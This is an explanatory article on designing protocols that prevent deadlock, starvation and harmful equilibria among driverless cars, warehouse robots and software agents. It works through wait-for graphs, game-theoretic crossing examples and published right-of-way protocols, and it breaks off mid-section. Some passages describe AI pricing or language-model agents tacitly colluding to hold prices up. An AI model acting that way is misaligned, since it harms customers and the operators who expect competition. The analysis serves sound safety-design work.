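# Designing protocols for interacting autonomous agents: preventing deadlock and harmful equilibria among vehicles and software agents

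## What deadlock and harmful equilibria are, and what a protocol can change

In August 2026, Miami New Times reported on a 21-second video of two driverless Waymo taxis that sat motionless at a Miami Beach intersection while traffic built up behind one of them. Seconds later, one of the cars turned right, ending the standoff.

Each car was an autonomous agent, a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, with no person approving each step. So are programs that bid for advertising space and language models that edit files on a company's server. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that developers build and test such systems in isolation, although they will soon have to interact with one another. Two agents that each behave sensibly may block each other or settle into a pattern that suits them and harms everyone else.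 Protocol design means choosing rules for how agents interact that make such outcomes rare, if possible without rebuilding the agents. It borrows from operating systems, where programmers encountered deadlock more than half a century ago, and from game theory and traffic control.

A protocol is the set of rules that fix what agents may do, say and promise when they interact, and the consequences of each. A strategy is the way one agent chooses its moves within those rules. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare the protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces and the strategy to a player's way of deciding on the next move. Protocols differ in how much choice of strategy they leave. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, designed a protocol for self-driving cars in which every car runs the same decision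 procedure, down to when it may change lanes, which leaves rival designers no choice of strategy. Competing companies will rarely accept such detailed rules, so a designer who sets rules for them should assume that each will write whatever strategy benefits it most.

An agent's local objective is the result its owner built it to pursue, such as getting a passenger home quickly or buying an advertising slot cheaply. The system goal is what the protocol's designer wants from all the agents together, such as a junction that clears or a market in which prices stay near costs. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish systems that try to maximise a global measure of success from systems in which each agent is designed to pursue only its own measure. In the second kind, the designer can pursue the system goal only through the protocol.

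### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

A deadlock is a state in which each agent in a group waits for another in the group, so none can proceed. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) gives the example of two programs that share a computer. One needs a file on a disk and waits for the disk channel. The other holds the channel but is waiting for the first to finish updating a file they share. Both will wait forever, even though neither needs more than the computer has.

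Four conditions together produce deadlock. Coffman and colleagues apply them to cars as well as programs, treating the patch of road under each car as the resource. For example, four cars could be stopped around a city block, one at each corner, each needing the space that the next car occupies.

1. Exclusive use: only one agent at a time can use the resource. Two cars cannot stand in the same place.
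2. Holding while waiting: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more. A car cannot give up its space until it gets the next one.
3. No forced release: nobody takes a resource from its holder before the holder has finished with it. No tow truck comes.
4. Circular waiting: the waits form a closed chain, from the first car round to the fourth and back to the first.

Engineers draw the chain as a wait-for graph, a diagram with an arrow from each agent to every agent it is waiting for. When there is only one of each resource and the other three conditions hold, a loop of arrows means deadlock. If a resource has several interchangeable units, a loop means only that deadlock is possible, because an agent outside the loop may free a unit.

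Since a deadlock needs all four conditions, a designer can prevent it by breaking any one of them. Exclusive use is the hardest to break, and for road space it is impossible. Forced release often clears a blockage that has already formed. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that in San Francisco in December 2025, two Waymo cars froze after hitting each other, a third stopped to wait for the path to clear, and the street stayed blocked until a company employee arrived. The third car was not part of a circular wait, because it waited for the pair and nothing suggests that the pair waited for it. Backing one car out of the way was therefore enough.

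A strict deadlock never ends by itself, so the Miami Beach standoff was at most close to a deadlock. It may have been closer to a livelock, in which agents keep acting or replying to one another without making progress. Two cars are in livelock if they repeatedly edge forward and brake at the same time, as are two language-model agents that keep asking each other for confirmation.

In starvation, one agent waits indefinitely while others keep proceeding, like a driver on a side road who never gets a gap in the main-road traffic. Lamport gives a simple example in *Session 9 Liveness*, part of an online tutorial on concurrent programs. Several processes share a flag that marks a resource as free or taken, and any process may take the resource when the flag reads "free". The program passes a check for deadlock and livelock, since some process always gets in. But the checking software also finds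 an endless run in which one process never enters, because another takes the resource each time it comes free. The remedy is to require that any process that repeatedly gets the chance to enter eventually does.

### Safety and liveness

Safety means that nothing bad ever happens, which for cars means no collision. Liveness means that every agent eventually proceeds. A protocol needs both, because safety is easy to achieve without liveness. Cai and colleagues note that the cars in their model would be safe if they all stopped forever, so they prove separately that every car reaches its destination.

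*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of safety and liveness, treating a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some identifiable point, after which no continuation can make the run satisfy it. A property P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that the whole run αβ satisfies P. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer can express any requirement on a run by combining the two kinds.

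A finite test can reveal a breach of safety, but observation alone can never reveal a breach of liveness, because the good thing might still happen later. Cai and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 250 time steps on each of three road maps and saw no collision and no deadlock. By the end, an average of 77% of the cars on the straight road had reached their destinations, compared with 36% on the small city grid and 43% on the large one. Because new cars kept entering the map, the unfinished trips do not refute liveness. Establishing it took a proof, since the finished trips were not enough. Lamport points out that adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. For example, an observer with a watch can refute the claim that every car clears the junction within two minutes.

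Liveness is usually harder to guarantee than safety. The safety proof for the cars covers all traffic conditions, given some assumptions about the cars, their communication and the traffic lights, but the liveness proof covers only sparse traffic, in which there are too few cars to fill the smallest loop of road on the map. Once a loop is full, each car waits for the space ahead of it to clear, and the cars deadlock in the same way as the four cars round the block, but in a larger ring.

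Sources use these terms differently. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, since a deadlock is a bad event that happens at an identifiable moment. Lamport complains that the condition usually called "deadlock freedom" also rules out livelock. A designer needs to know that all three failures stop some agent from ever proceeding, and that a rule against deadlock alone does not guarantee liveness.

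### Equilibria that do harm

Agents can also reach a bad outcome while all of them are free to move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. Equilibria are not bad in themselves, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein include a similar property, which they call stability, in their list of what a protocol designer should want. Stability means that no company should have an incentive to rebuild its agents with a different, manipulative strategy.

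A harmful equilibrium is much worse for the system, or for people outside it, than another outcome the agents could reach. Suppose 100 delivery vans choose between a main road that always takes 100 minutes and a shortcut that takes as many minutes as there are vans on it. If all of them take the shortcut, each trip takes 100 minutes, for a total of 10,000, and no van would save time by switching to the main road. If half of them took the main road instead, the other half would need only 50 minutes each, and the total would fall to 7,500.

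The price of anarchy is the ratio between the total cost in the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible total cost. For the vans it is 10,000 divided by 7,500, or about 1.33. The vans would not keep to the better arrangement on their own, though, because any van on the main road could cut its trip from 100 minutes to 51 by switching back.

In markets, tacit collusion means that agents hold prices or bids away from the competitive level without agreeing to do so. For example, two pricing programs might keep an item's price at $10 when competition would lower it to $6, because each has learned that the other matches every cut. Bid suppression means that buyers bid below the competitive benchmark for any reason, such as collusion, bad tuning or a lack of information.

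### Why the two failures need different cures

No waiting agent gains from a deadlock, but in a harmful equilibrium some agents may gain by making others worse off, and those agents (or their owners) will resist attempts to fix it. The two pricing programs, for example, earn an extra $4 on every sale, so their owners have an incentive to get around any rule the market operator introduces.

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in a similar way. Miscoordination is when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, conflict is when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion is when agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where people want them to compete. Most deadlocks at a junction are close to miscoordination, because each car would gain slightly by going first but loses far more if it can't move at all. The vans on the shortcut are in conflict, and the pricing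 programs are colluding.

A shared rule can prevent much of the miscoordination among agents with the same goal, because they have no reason to break it. For example, one agent can announce what it will do and the others can adjust. An experiment in the same report tested what happens without a shared rule. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American convention of pulling to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Paired together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the figures don't estimate how often this would happen on real roads, but they show that agents can block an ambulance even when each follows a sound convention.

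Making agents more capable will not fix both failures. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise when agents' objectives differ from what everyone else wants, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively.

Designers also cannot always tell which failure they are looking at. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion between language-model agents, summarises work by Idowu and colleagues, who list the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem. For example, a road authority hopes that two vehicle fleets will learn to give way to each other, but two sellers that learn to do the same raise prices.

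### What a designer can change, and who has the power to change it

A designer has five levers.

| Lever | What it sets | At a junction | In a market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Who goes first and who goes next | The car that arrived first crosses first | All bids take effect at the same moment |
| Messages and commitments | What agents tell one another, and which promises bind them | A car reserves a time slot | A bidder puts down a deposit |
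| Objectives | What each agent gains or loses from an outcome | A charge for blocking the junction | A fee or rebate that changes which bid pays best |
| Permitted actions | What no agent may do | No entry until the exit is clear | No bid below a reserve price |
| Enforcement | What follows a breach | A fine or a lost permit | Exclusion from the auction |

A commitment is a promise about future action that the agent cannot break, or can break only by incurring a stated penalty. Plain messages are weaker. Zlotkin and Rosenschein observe that two cars approaching an intersection can read each other's goals from their lanes, but neither can see how much the other values getting through. If the rules require cars to report that value, a car's designer may benefit from having it misreport. A social law is a restriction on actions that the designer imposes on all agents in advance so that their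 separate plans do not conflict. The restricted game is what remains once some actions are forbidden.

Few parties control all five levers. A fleet operator can change its own cars' objectives and have them exchange messages, but it has no control over a competitor's cars. A road authority can set rules for every vehicle, but only on its own roads, and it usually doesn't regulate the vehicles' software. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* mentions a case in which an authority and an operator both restricted permitted actions. California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving for all its cars, including those in Miami. A market operator decides when bids count, what bidders can see and whom to exclude, but it can influence bidders' objectives, which their owners set, only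 through fees and payments.

A software platform is in the strongest position to enforce a rule, because it can make some breaches impossible. Coffman and colleagues describe two ways of imposing a rule on programs: building it into the system so that no program can violate it, or requiring programmers to follow a convention. IBM's OS/360 operating system used a built-in rule. The component that started each job step acquired storage, devices and data sets in a fixed order, which ruled out some deadlocks between steps. But programs could still use the system's own queueing commands to lock resources in any order, and so create a circular wait.

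## How to find the failure before writing the rules

Which of the five levers a designer should use depends on what would go wrong without a rule. A designer can often find out what to expect before writing any rules, in five steps:

1. List the agents, the resources they compete for, and the outsiders who bear the consequences.
2. Draw the wait-for graph and look for loops.
3. List the equilibria.
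4. Compare the worst equilibrium with the best outcome the agents could reach.
5. Ask whether the same agents will meet repeatedly, since that can create equilibria that a single meeting lacks.

### Resources and waits

The list of resources should include more than road space or files. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (2018) describes two cars in one lane, approaching a junction where every car must reserve its path in advance. The front car can't get a reservation because its path crosses those of cars that already have one. The car behind is going a different way and gets its reservation. If its path also crosses the front car's, the front car has to wait for space that the rear car has reserved, while the rear car waits for the front car to move. A designer who listed only road space would see one car queuing behind another and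 miss the loop.

Outsiders matter because they can change which outcome is worst. It may make little difference which of two cars crosses first, unless an ambulance is stuck behind one of them.

The graph is simple to draw. For resources that come in single units, Temple University's computing course *CIS 307* draws an arrow from one agent to another if the second holds something the first has requested. The designer then starts at any agent and follows the arrows. If the path returns to an agent already on it, there is a loop. If it reaches an agent that isn't waiting for anyone, the designer goes back to the last fork and tries another arrow. This method is called depth-first search, and *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* (2026) uses it to find deadlocks among driverless industrial vehicles. In one of its examples, three vehicles wait in a loop and three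 more are stuck without forming a loop of their own. A designer should look for the loop first, because moving a vehicle queuing behind it frees none of the vehicles inside it.

When a resource has several interchangeable units, a loop is only a warning. To tell whether the agents are deadlocked, Coffman and colleagues check whether there is an order in which they can all finish. Suppose a server has three database connections and three agents hold one each. Agents A and B both need a second connection, so they may be waiting for each other, but C needs nothing more. C can finish and return its connection, A can take it, finish and return two, and then B can finish, so there is no deadlock. If C also needed a second connection, nobody could finish, and all three would be deadlocked.

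A program that hands out resources has a record of who is waiting for what, so it can keep the graph up to date. Without this information, only rough signs remain, such as every agent being suspended at once, according to a University of Virginia course reading. On a road, an observer has to infer the graph's arrows from how cars move. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches simulated traffic for deadlocks. The tool draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stood practically still for about five seconds and its predicted paths for the two cars overlap in space and time.

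Cheng and colleagues tried the tool on two driving systems: Roach, which learned to drive by trial and error, and OpenCDA, whose cars exchange messages. It flagged an average of 65.4 deadlocks with Roach and 122.8 with OpenCDA, which they take as a sign that Roach cooperates better. But people who watched the recordings confirmed only 46.4 and 48.2 of these, which is hardly a difference. A plain timer that flags stationary cars would give a designer an even larger share of false deadlocks. People confirmed only 46% of those it flagged with Roach and 20% with OpenCDA, compared with 68% and 40% for the tool.

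### Four cars that each yield to the right

Suppose four cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, one from each direction, and all want to go straight on. They drive on the right, and each must yield to the car on its right. The car from the south has the eastern car on its right, so it waits. The eastern car waits for the northern one, the northern for the western, and the western for the southern:

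south → east → north → west → south

Nobody can move, although the middle of the junction is empty. Three cars would not get stuck. Without the western car, the northern car has nobody on its right, so it goes first, followed by the eastern car and then the southern one. A designer who tested the rule with only two or three cars would miss the deadlock. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) simulates a crossroads where cars yield to the left instead. Its law-abiding cars apply this rule only when fewer than four cars are present. With four, they look for a car that is clearly closer to the centre and otherwise pick an order at random.

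Each car here holds a right of way, whereas in the earlier example of cars around a city block, each held the patch of road that the next one needed. The southern car keeps its priority over the western car while waiting for the eastern one. The four conditions for deadlock apply to these priorities, and each condition suggests a different rule.

| Condition | At the crossroads | Rule that would break it |
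|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Two cars whose paths cross can't both go | None at ground level; a bridge would do it |
| Holding while waiting | Each car keeps its priority over the car on its left while it waits for the car on its right | A controller gives one car the whole crossing in a single step |
| No forced release | Nobody can cancel a car's priority | A police officer overrules one car and waves on the car to its left |
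| Circular waiting | The four waits form a loop | In a tie, the northern car goes first, then the others in a fixed order |

*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) argues for breaking the circular wait while keeping exclusive use, which prevents collisions. In its protocol, a car needs permission from every other car it expects to answer, and each car may give permission to only one car at a time. Two cars that ask at once can therefore block each other, so the one with the newer request withdraws it and lets the other go.

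After choosing a rule, the designer should redraw the graph, because reversing one arrow can close a different loop. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a thesis on warehouse robots, describes systems in which each repair causes another deadlock, until the robots are back where they started.

*OpenRing* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies warehouse vehicles that follow a planned order at each crossing. If the order becomes inconsistent, vehicles can end up waiting for one another in a circle even with room in every aisle, so more space doesn't help. Full aisles can also form a loop. If each stretch of aisle holds two vehicles, eight are enough to fill the aisles around a block and trap one another, even if the rest of the floor is empty. When vehicles kept strictly to the planned order, 80 of 126 simulated runs ended in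 deadlock. None did when the system also checked each move for loops and let the order lapse after a limited time.

### The crossing game

The graph shows who is waiting for whom, but not what agents will do when they can choose. Suppose two cars, A and B, approach a crossing with no right-of-way rule. Each decides to go or wait without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs, with A's first.

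| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| A waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A cell is an equilibrium if neither car would gain by changing only its own choice. If both go, either would gain by waiting, raising its payoff from −10 to 1. If both wait, either would gain by going. If A goes and B waits, A's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if it waited instead, and B's would fall from 1 to −10 if it went, so this cell is an equilibrium. So is the cell where B goes and A waits. Both are pure equilibria, because neither car chooses at random.

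There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both cars choose at random. Let p be the probability that B goes. By going, A can expect −10p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 13p. By waiting, it can expect p, because it gets 1 if B goes and nothing otherwise. A will choose at random only if both options are equally good:

3 − 13p = p, so p = 3/14, or about 21%.

The same reasoning applies to B, so the probability that both cars wait is (11/14)², about 62%, and the probability that both go is (3/14)², about 5%. The expected payoff is 3/14, about 0.21, for each car and 0.43 for the two together. When one goes and the other waits, they get 4 together, so the best reachable outcome is worth about nine times as much as the worst equilibrium.

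The standoff becomes more likely as the harm from a crash increases. The lecture notes *NETS 412* (Roth, 2017) use a similar game in which each driver's payoff is -100 for a crash, 1 for crossing alone and 0 for waiting. In its mixed equilibrium, both drivers stop about 98% of the time. This would look like a deadlock to an observer, though either driver could safely go while the other waits.

Suppose that a roadside device flips a coin before each encounter and shows one car a green light and the other a red one. Each car has an expected payoff of 2, the average of 3 and 1, and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. The car with the red light knows the other has a green one, so it would get −10 instead of 1 by going. The car with the green light would get 0 instead of 3 by waiting. Roth calls this a correlated equilibrium because a shared signal links the cars' choices. The cars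 could not achieve it by each flipping their own coin.

### Why the worst equilibrium should decide

The coin flip adds a good equilibrium but doesn't remove the bad one. If each car expects the other to ignore the light, neither gains by paying attention to it, and both may as well go with probability 3/14 as before. If the road authority also fines any car that enters on red, and the fine lowers that car's payoff by more than 3, then going on red always has a negative payoff, while waiting never does. So the car with the red light waits, the other car goes, and no other equilibrium is left. Making it impossible to enter on red would have the same effect, by turning the crossing into a restricted game.

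The two rules differ only in the bad equilibria they leave possible. This difference matters because the designer can't choose which equilibrium the agents will reach. Comparing the rules by their best equilibrium would show no benefit from either, because the crossing has an equilibrium worth 4 in total even without a rule, and no rule can improve on that.

Identical agents are especially likely to miss the good ones. Two cars from the same fleet that run the same software and see mirror images of the same scene have nothing to tell them which should go. The only equilibrium in which they behave alike is the mixed one. And its 5% chance of a crash applies only to a single round. If both cars wait and then try again with the same odds, about 12% of encounters end with both of them going, because waiting only postpones the outcome. (Cars that planned for several rounds would choose somewhat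 different odds.)

Agents with different designs may also aim at different equilibria. Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments*, analyse a junction where two cars report when they want to cross. They find that there are usually several equilibria, that the cars may prefer different ones, and that cars aiming at different equilibria may not reach any.

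This standard can be too strict. The mixed equilibrium is fragile because if A believes that B goes even slightly more often than 3 times in 14, A should always wait, and then B should always go. Cars that often meet would probably settle into one of the pure equilibria. If removing a bad equilibrium means long delays for everyone, good evidence that agents almost never reach it could justify leaving it in. But cars that meet only once can't learn from each other, and a road authority can't test every pairing of software. Without such evidence, it is safer to judge a rule by its worst equilibrium.

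### When the same agents meet again

Two delivery vans that meet at the same crossing every morning can do better by taking turns going first, which gives each an average payoff of 2 without a traffic light. Neither gains by breaking the pattern, because each morning's outcome is itself an equilibrium.

In a market, repetition can make the outcome worse. Suppose the two pricing programs from the earlier example share 100 customers a day. If both charge $10, each makes 50 sales and earns $4 more on each sale than at the competitive price of $6, which adds up to $200 a day. If one undercuts the other by a cent, it wins all 100 customers and earns almost $400 instead, so the high price would not be an equilibrium in a market that opened for only one day.

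But suppose the market may open again, and that each program will respond to a cut by charging $6 from then on. A program that cuts its price gains almost $200 on the first day and loses $200 on every later day. If δ is the probability that another day follows, keeping the price at $10 is worth $200/(1 − δ) in total, while cutting it is worth at most $400. Keeping the price at $10 therefore earns more whenever δ is greater than one half.

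The designer should ask how often the same software and owners will meet, as well as how often the same machines will. Two particular taxis may never meet again, but their companies' driving programs may meet many times a day. A suspicious price doesn't prove that the agents have reached a collusive equilibrium, since low bids in an auction may come from bad tuning.

### What the game leaves out

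The crossing game assumes that each car knows the other's payoffs. At Sayin and colleagues' junction, the cars' preferred times are private, the car that reports the earlier time crosses first, and each car must cross at the time it is given. Suppose crossing takes 4 seconds. Car A wants to cross at second 10 and can't arrive sooner, while car B wants to cross at second 11 but could arrive by second 7. If both report honestly, A crosses at 10 and B at about 14, three seconds late. If B reports second 9 instead, it crosses first, only two seconds early, and A has to wait until about 13, even though A wanted to cross before B. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, because B does better by misreporting.

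Human drivers don't always obey the signal. In the crossing game, a car with a green light should go only if the chance that the other car will run the red light is below 3/14, or about 21%. With Roth's payoffs, the limit is 1 in 101. If a crash is that bad, even a few reckless drivers will make a careful car wait at a green light. A rule that works among machines may therefore lead to standoffs in mixed traffic.

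Pruekprasert and colleagues include several kinds of bad driver in their simulated crossroads. Some always believe they have priority but still consider what other cars do, so calculating equilibria can help predict their behavior. It doesn't help with others, who choose their acceleration at random at every step.

Agents that learn may settle into patterns that aren't Nash equilibria. Roth shows that if every agent uses a standard learning method that does almost as well as the best single action in hindsight, their record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this wider class, no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. With k possible actions, the record comes within ε of such an equilibrium after about 4·log(k)/ε² rounds, however many agents there are.

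These patterns can include plainly bad moves. In Roth's example, two players always choose the same action as each other, spending a third of the rounds on each of three actions. Each player gains 1 in rounds with either of the first two actions and loses 1.1 in rounds with the third, for an average of 0.3. A player who alone switched to a single fixed action would average 0 or less, so neither wants to switch, even though both would do better if they avoided the third action. For learning agents, the designer should therefore search this wider class for the worst outcome.

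### Choosing a candidate remedy

One system may need several of the remedies below. For example, a junction may need an ordering rule to prevent deadlock and a fine to make cars follow it.

| Diagnosis | Candidate remedy |
|---|---|
| Loop in the wait-for graph | An order with a definite first place and a rule for ties |
| Loop that includes reservations | Reservations only for the car at the front of each lane |
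| Agents keep reacting without making progress | A random delay, or a rule that names one agent to back off |
| One agent waits while others keep passing | A queue, or a limit on how often others may go first |
| Several good equilibria and no way to choose between them | A shared signal, such as a traffic light or a coin flip |
| Bad equilibrium that remains despite the signal | A penalty larger than the gain from disobeying, or a ban on the action |
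| Agents gain by misreporting what they want | Payments or allocation rules that make honesty the best strategy |
| Equilibrium that suits the agents but harms outsiders | Fees or rebates that make the agents bear the cost of the harm |
| Harmful equilibrium that depends on repeated meetings | Less information about rivals' moves, combined with monitoring |
| Low bids with no known cause | Tests of the bidding software before any change to the rules |

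## Right-of-way rules that put vehicles in order

Four cars that each yield to the car on their right get stuck because each is waiting for another. An ordering rule replaces these one-to-one comparisons with a queue that every car can work out for itself.

### What an ordering rule must supply

All the cars must compute the same queue. If cars A and B each put themselves first, they may collide, and if each puts the other first, both wait. The queue must also have no loops, so if A goes before B and B before C, C never goes before A. No car may stay last forever, a failure called starvation.

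Loops can come from rules that look harmless. Suppose cars cross in order of arrival, except that arrivals less than a second apart count as a tie, which the car with the lower ID number wins. Car 3 arrives at second 0, car 2 at 0.8 and car 1 at 1.6. Car 2 ties with car 3 and beats it, and car 1 ties with car 2 and beats it. But car 3 arrived 1.6 seconds before car 1, which is no tie, so car 1 has to wait for car 3:

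car 3 → car 2 → car 1 → car 3

The designer can avoid this by rounding every arrival time down to a whole second before comparing them. Cars 2 and 3 then both count as arriving at second 0 and car 1 at second 1, so sorting by time and then by ID gives the order 2, 3, 1. Sorting can't produce a loop, because each car has one place on a single list.

Cars can also fail to agree on a queue. In the simulated crossroads of Pruekprasert and colleagues, each law-abiding car independently picks a queue at random, so four cars may start with four different queues. When the others move in ways its queue didn't predict, a car looks for the queue that best fits their movements. If the new queue would have it accelerate harder, the car adopts it only one time in four, in case another driver is reckless.

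### Five common rules

| Rule | Who goes first | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | The car with the highest rank, such as any car on the main road | A low-ranked car starves if higher-ranked cars keep arriving |
| Yield to the right | The car with nobody on its right | With a car on every approach, nobody goes first |
| First come, first served, with a tie-break | The car that arrived earliest, or the lower ID in a tie | Cars may disagree about who arrived first, and a car that can't move yet holds up everyone after it |
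| Rotating token | The approach that holds the token, which then passes to the next | Empty approaches waste their turns, and a lost token stops everyone |
| Random delay | The car whose random wait ends first | Two cars may start together, and bad luck has no time limit |

First come, first served prevents starvation because only a limited number of cars can arrive before any given one, but it can be slow. In *LIVEPOINT*, a paper on robots in tight spaces, Chen and Chandra (2025) note that it leads to congestion when several vehicles arrive at once. They also observe that right-hand rules don't generalise well because they rely on an order fixed in advance, and that random nudges often send robots along poor paths. Letting vehicles bid for priority is more flexible but takes more messages.

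A designer can combine rules to cover their separate weaknesses. For example, the designer can rank cars by how long they have been waiting and use IDs only to break ties. A car that keeps losing then moves up the ranking until it wins.

### A protocol that every car runs

Cai and colleagues use this combination, together with each car's position on the road, in their protocol for self-driving cars. The cars move between the squares of a grid, and each car takes one turn per time step, as follows.

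1. Precedence: among cars heading the same way on neighbouring lanes, the one further ahead decides first, so that those behind can react to it. Cars level with each other have equal precedence, and the protocol doesn't rank cars on different roads. A loop is impossible, because some car would have to be ahead of itself.
2. Intended action: each car scores its possible moves against ten ranked rules, with safety and traffic law above progress, and picks the best. At this stage it leaves out the check for collisions with moving cars. Otherwise no car would ever propose a lane change that needs another car to make room.
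3. Conflict requests: a car that intends to change lanes sends a request to any nearby car whose plan conflicts with its own, provided that the other car has the same heading and doesn't have higher precedence. It sends none if the lane change would be unsafe even with the other car braking as hard as it can.
4. Conflict clusters: each car lists the cars to which it has sent a request or from which it has received one. These are its rivals for this time step.
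5. Token counts: a car's count goes up by one whenever it fails to make progress and returns to zero when it succeeds. The car with the highest count in its own cluster wins, and the ID settles ties.
6. Final action: a car may change lanes only if it has won and the collision check now passes. A car that received a request and lost must brake. The other cars that can't carry out their plans take their best move straight ahead or brake.

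Because each car considers only its own rivals, some cars give way unnecessarily. Suppose car A has 5 tokens, B has 4 and C has 3, and B's planned lane change conflicts with both A's and C's. A wins, so B brakes. C has only B in its cluster and loses to it, so C also brakes, even though B won't change lanes in this step. This wastes a little time but can't produce a deadlock, because the car with the most tokens never has to wait for a rival.

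Braking also keeps the cars safe. Each car may always brake at full strength in a straight line until it stops, and no other car may make a move that would cause a collision if it did. In the simulations, a car travels at up to three squares per step and can reduce its speed by one square per step at each step. A car braking from top speed therefore covers two more squares, then one, before stopping, and the cars around it must leave those three squares usable.

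### What the proofs cover

The safety proof assumes that every car can initially brake without hitting anything. The protocol allows only moves that cause no collision and leave every car still able to brake safely. Each step therefore begins with every car able to brake safely, so the argument holds for as long as the cars drive and for any number of cars.

Cai and colleagues assume in their proofs that requests and token counts arrive without error, that all cars are of one type, that the roadway has no obstacles and that no road has more than two lanes in each direction. They also assume that every intersection has traffic lights, which prevent collisions as long as cars obey them. The lights decide who crosses a junction, because conflict requests deal only with lane changes. The proofs therefore do not show that cars could settle right of way among themselves at a crossroads without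 lights.

The liveness proof works backwards from the exits. The front car on a road that leads off the map can eventually leave, then the car behind it can, and then the cars on the roads that feed into that one. Token counts ensure that any car that needs to change lanes eventually can. The traffic lights must also stay red long enough for waiting cars to change lanes.

Loops of road break this argument unless there is a gap somewhere in the loop. If M is the number of squares in the smallest loop, leaving out those inside intersections, the proof requires the number of cars N to satisfy

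N < M − 1.

For a block with 40 such squares, the limit is 38 cars on the whole map, however large the rest of it is. Cai and colleagues call the condition conservative because it accounts for the worst possible arrangement of cars and destinations. Their deadlock-free simulations included more cars than the condition permits, so deadlocks above the limit may be uncommon, but the proof does not cover a city at rush hour, which would have far more cars than the limit.

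In the 2023 journal version, Cai and colleagues call the rules a behavioral contract and add that it makes assigning blame possible. If every car that follows the contract is safe, a collision means that some car broke it or one of the assumptions failed.

### Why safe distances don't guarantee progress

Blame is also the starting point of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. RSS specifies how much distance a car must keep so that nobody can blame it for a crash, even if the car ahead brakes without warning. It measures distances along and across the lane, which makes them hard to apply at junctions and merges. In *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) Rules*, Khayatian, Mehrabian and colleagues base the distances on the cars' planned paths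 instead. A conflict zone is any place where two paths come too close. The car that is expected to reach the zone first normally has priority, and the other car must always be able to stop before the zone.

The second car's stopping distance is

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b,

where v is its speed, ρ the delay before it learns that the first car has stopped, a the acceleration it might be using in the meantime and b its braking rate. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking at 8 m/s², this comes to 2 + 0.1 + 7.6, or about 9.7 metres. The distances run from the centres of the cars, so for two five-metre cars the rule adds another 5 metres. The second car must then stay 14.7 metres from the zone until the first can no longer stop inside it. Khayatian and colleagues tested this by making the first car brake at every tenth of a second over a 30-second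 period, and the two cars never came closer than 5 metres.

These rules specify when a car must hold back, but all the cars can hold back at once without breaking any rule. In *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design*, Cai (2021) makes the same criticism of RSS, that it doesn't guarantee progress.

Khayatian and colleagues demonstrate the problem by simulating four cars that approach a crossroads at the same speed and distance, all turning left. Each car's path crosses those of two others. A car may reach one conflict zone first but not the next, so it may have priority over one neighbour and have to yield to the other. Applying first come, first served separately to each zone therefore produces a loop in which each car waits for another. In the simulation, all four cars slowed to a stop and stayed there. A single queue for the whole junction would avoid the loop, but it might also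 make cars wait for each other when their paths don't cross.

One solution keeps the separate zones and breaks any loops. Each car broadcasts a list of the cars it is yielding to, and they all build the same wait-for graph from these lists. If the graph contains a loop, the cars calculate each car's average arrival time at its zones. The car with the lowest average becomes the leader, with ties going to the lower ID, and gets priority at all its zones. The cars repeat this until no loops remain.

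Cars can't change speed instantly, so the same loop may reappear when they recalculate a tenth of a second later. The same car remains leader, though, because it doesn't have to slow down while the others do, so its average stays the lowest. With this addition, the four cars slowed at first but had all returned to 10 metres per second after about seven seconds. This result comes from a single scenario with reliable messages. Khayatian and colleagues leave late messages and cars that lie about their position for future work.

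### Breaking ties at random

IDs settle ties only if cars can read each other's IDs. If they can't, a fixed rule can leave identical cars stuck. Pruekprasert and colleagues refer to a result from the theory of concurrent programs that no deterministic method can avoid such standoffs, and they use randomness instead.

A car in their simulation recognises a deadlock when every car has stopped and its own queue correctly predicts that they will all stay put. If it believes it is first in the queue, or if it already detected the deadlock a tenth of a second earlier, it pulls forward with probability 0.25. With four cars drawing independently, the probability that exactly one moves is

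4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 42%.

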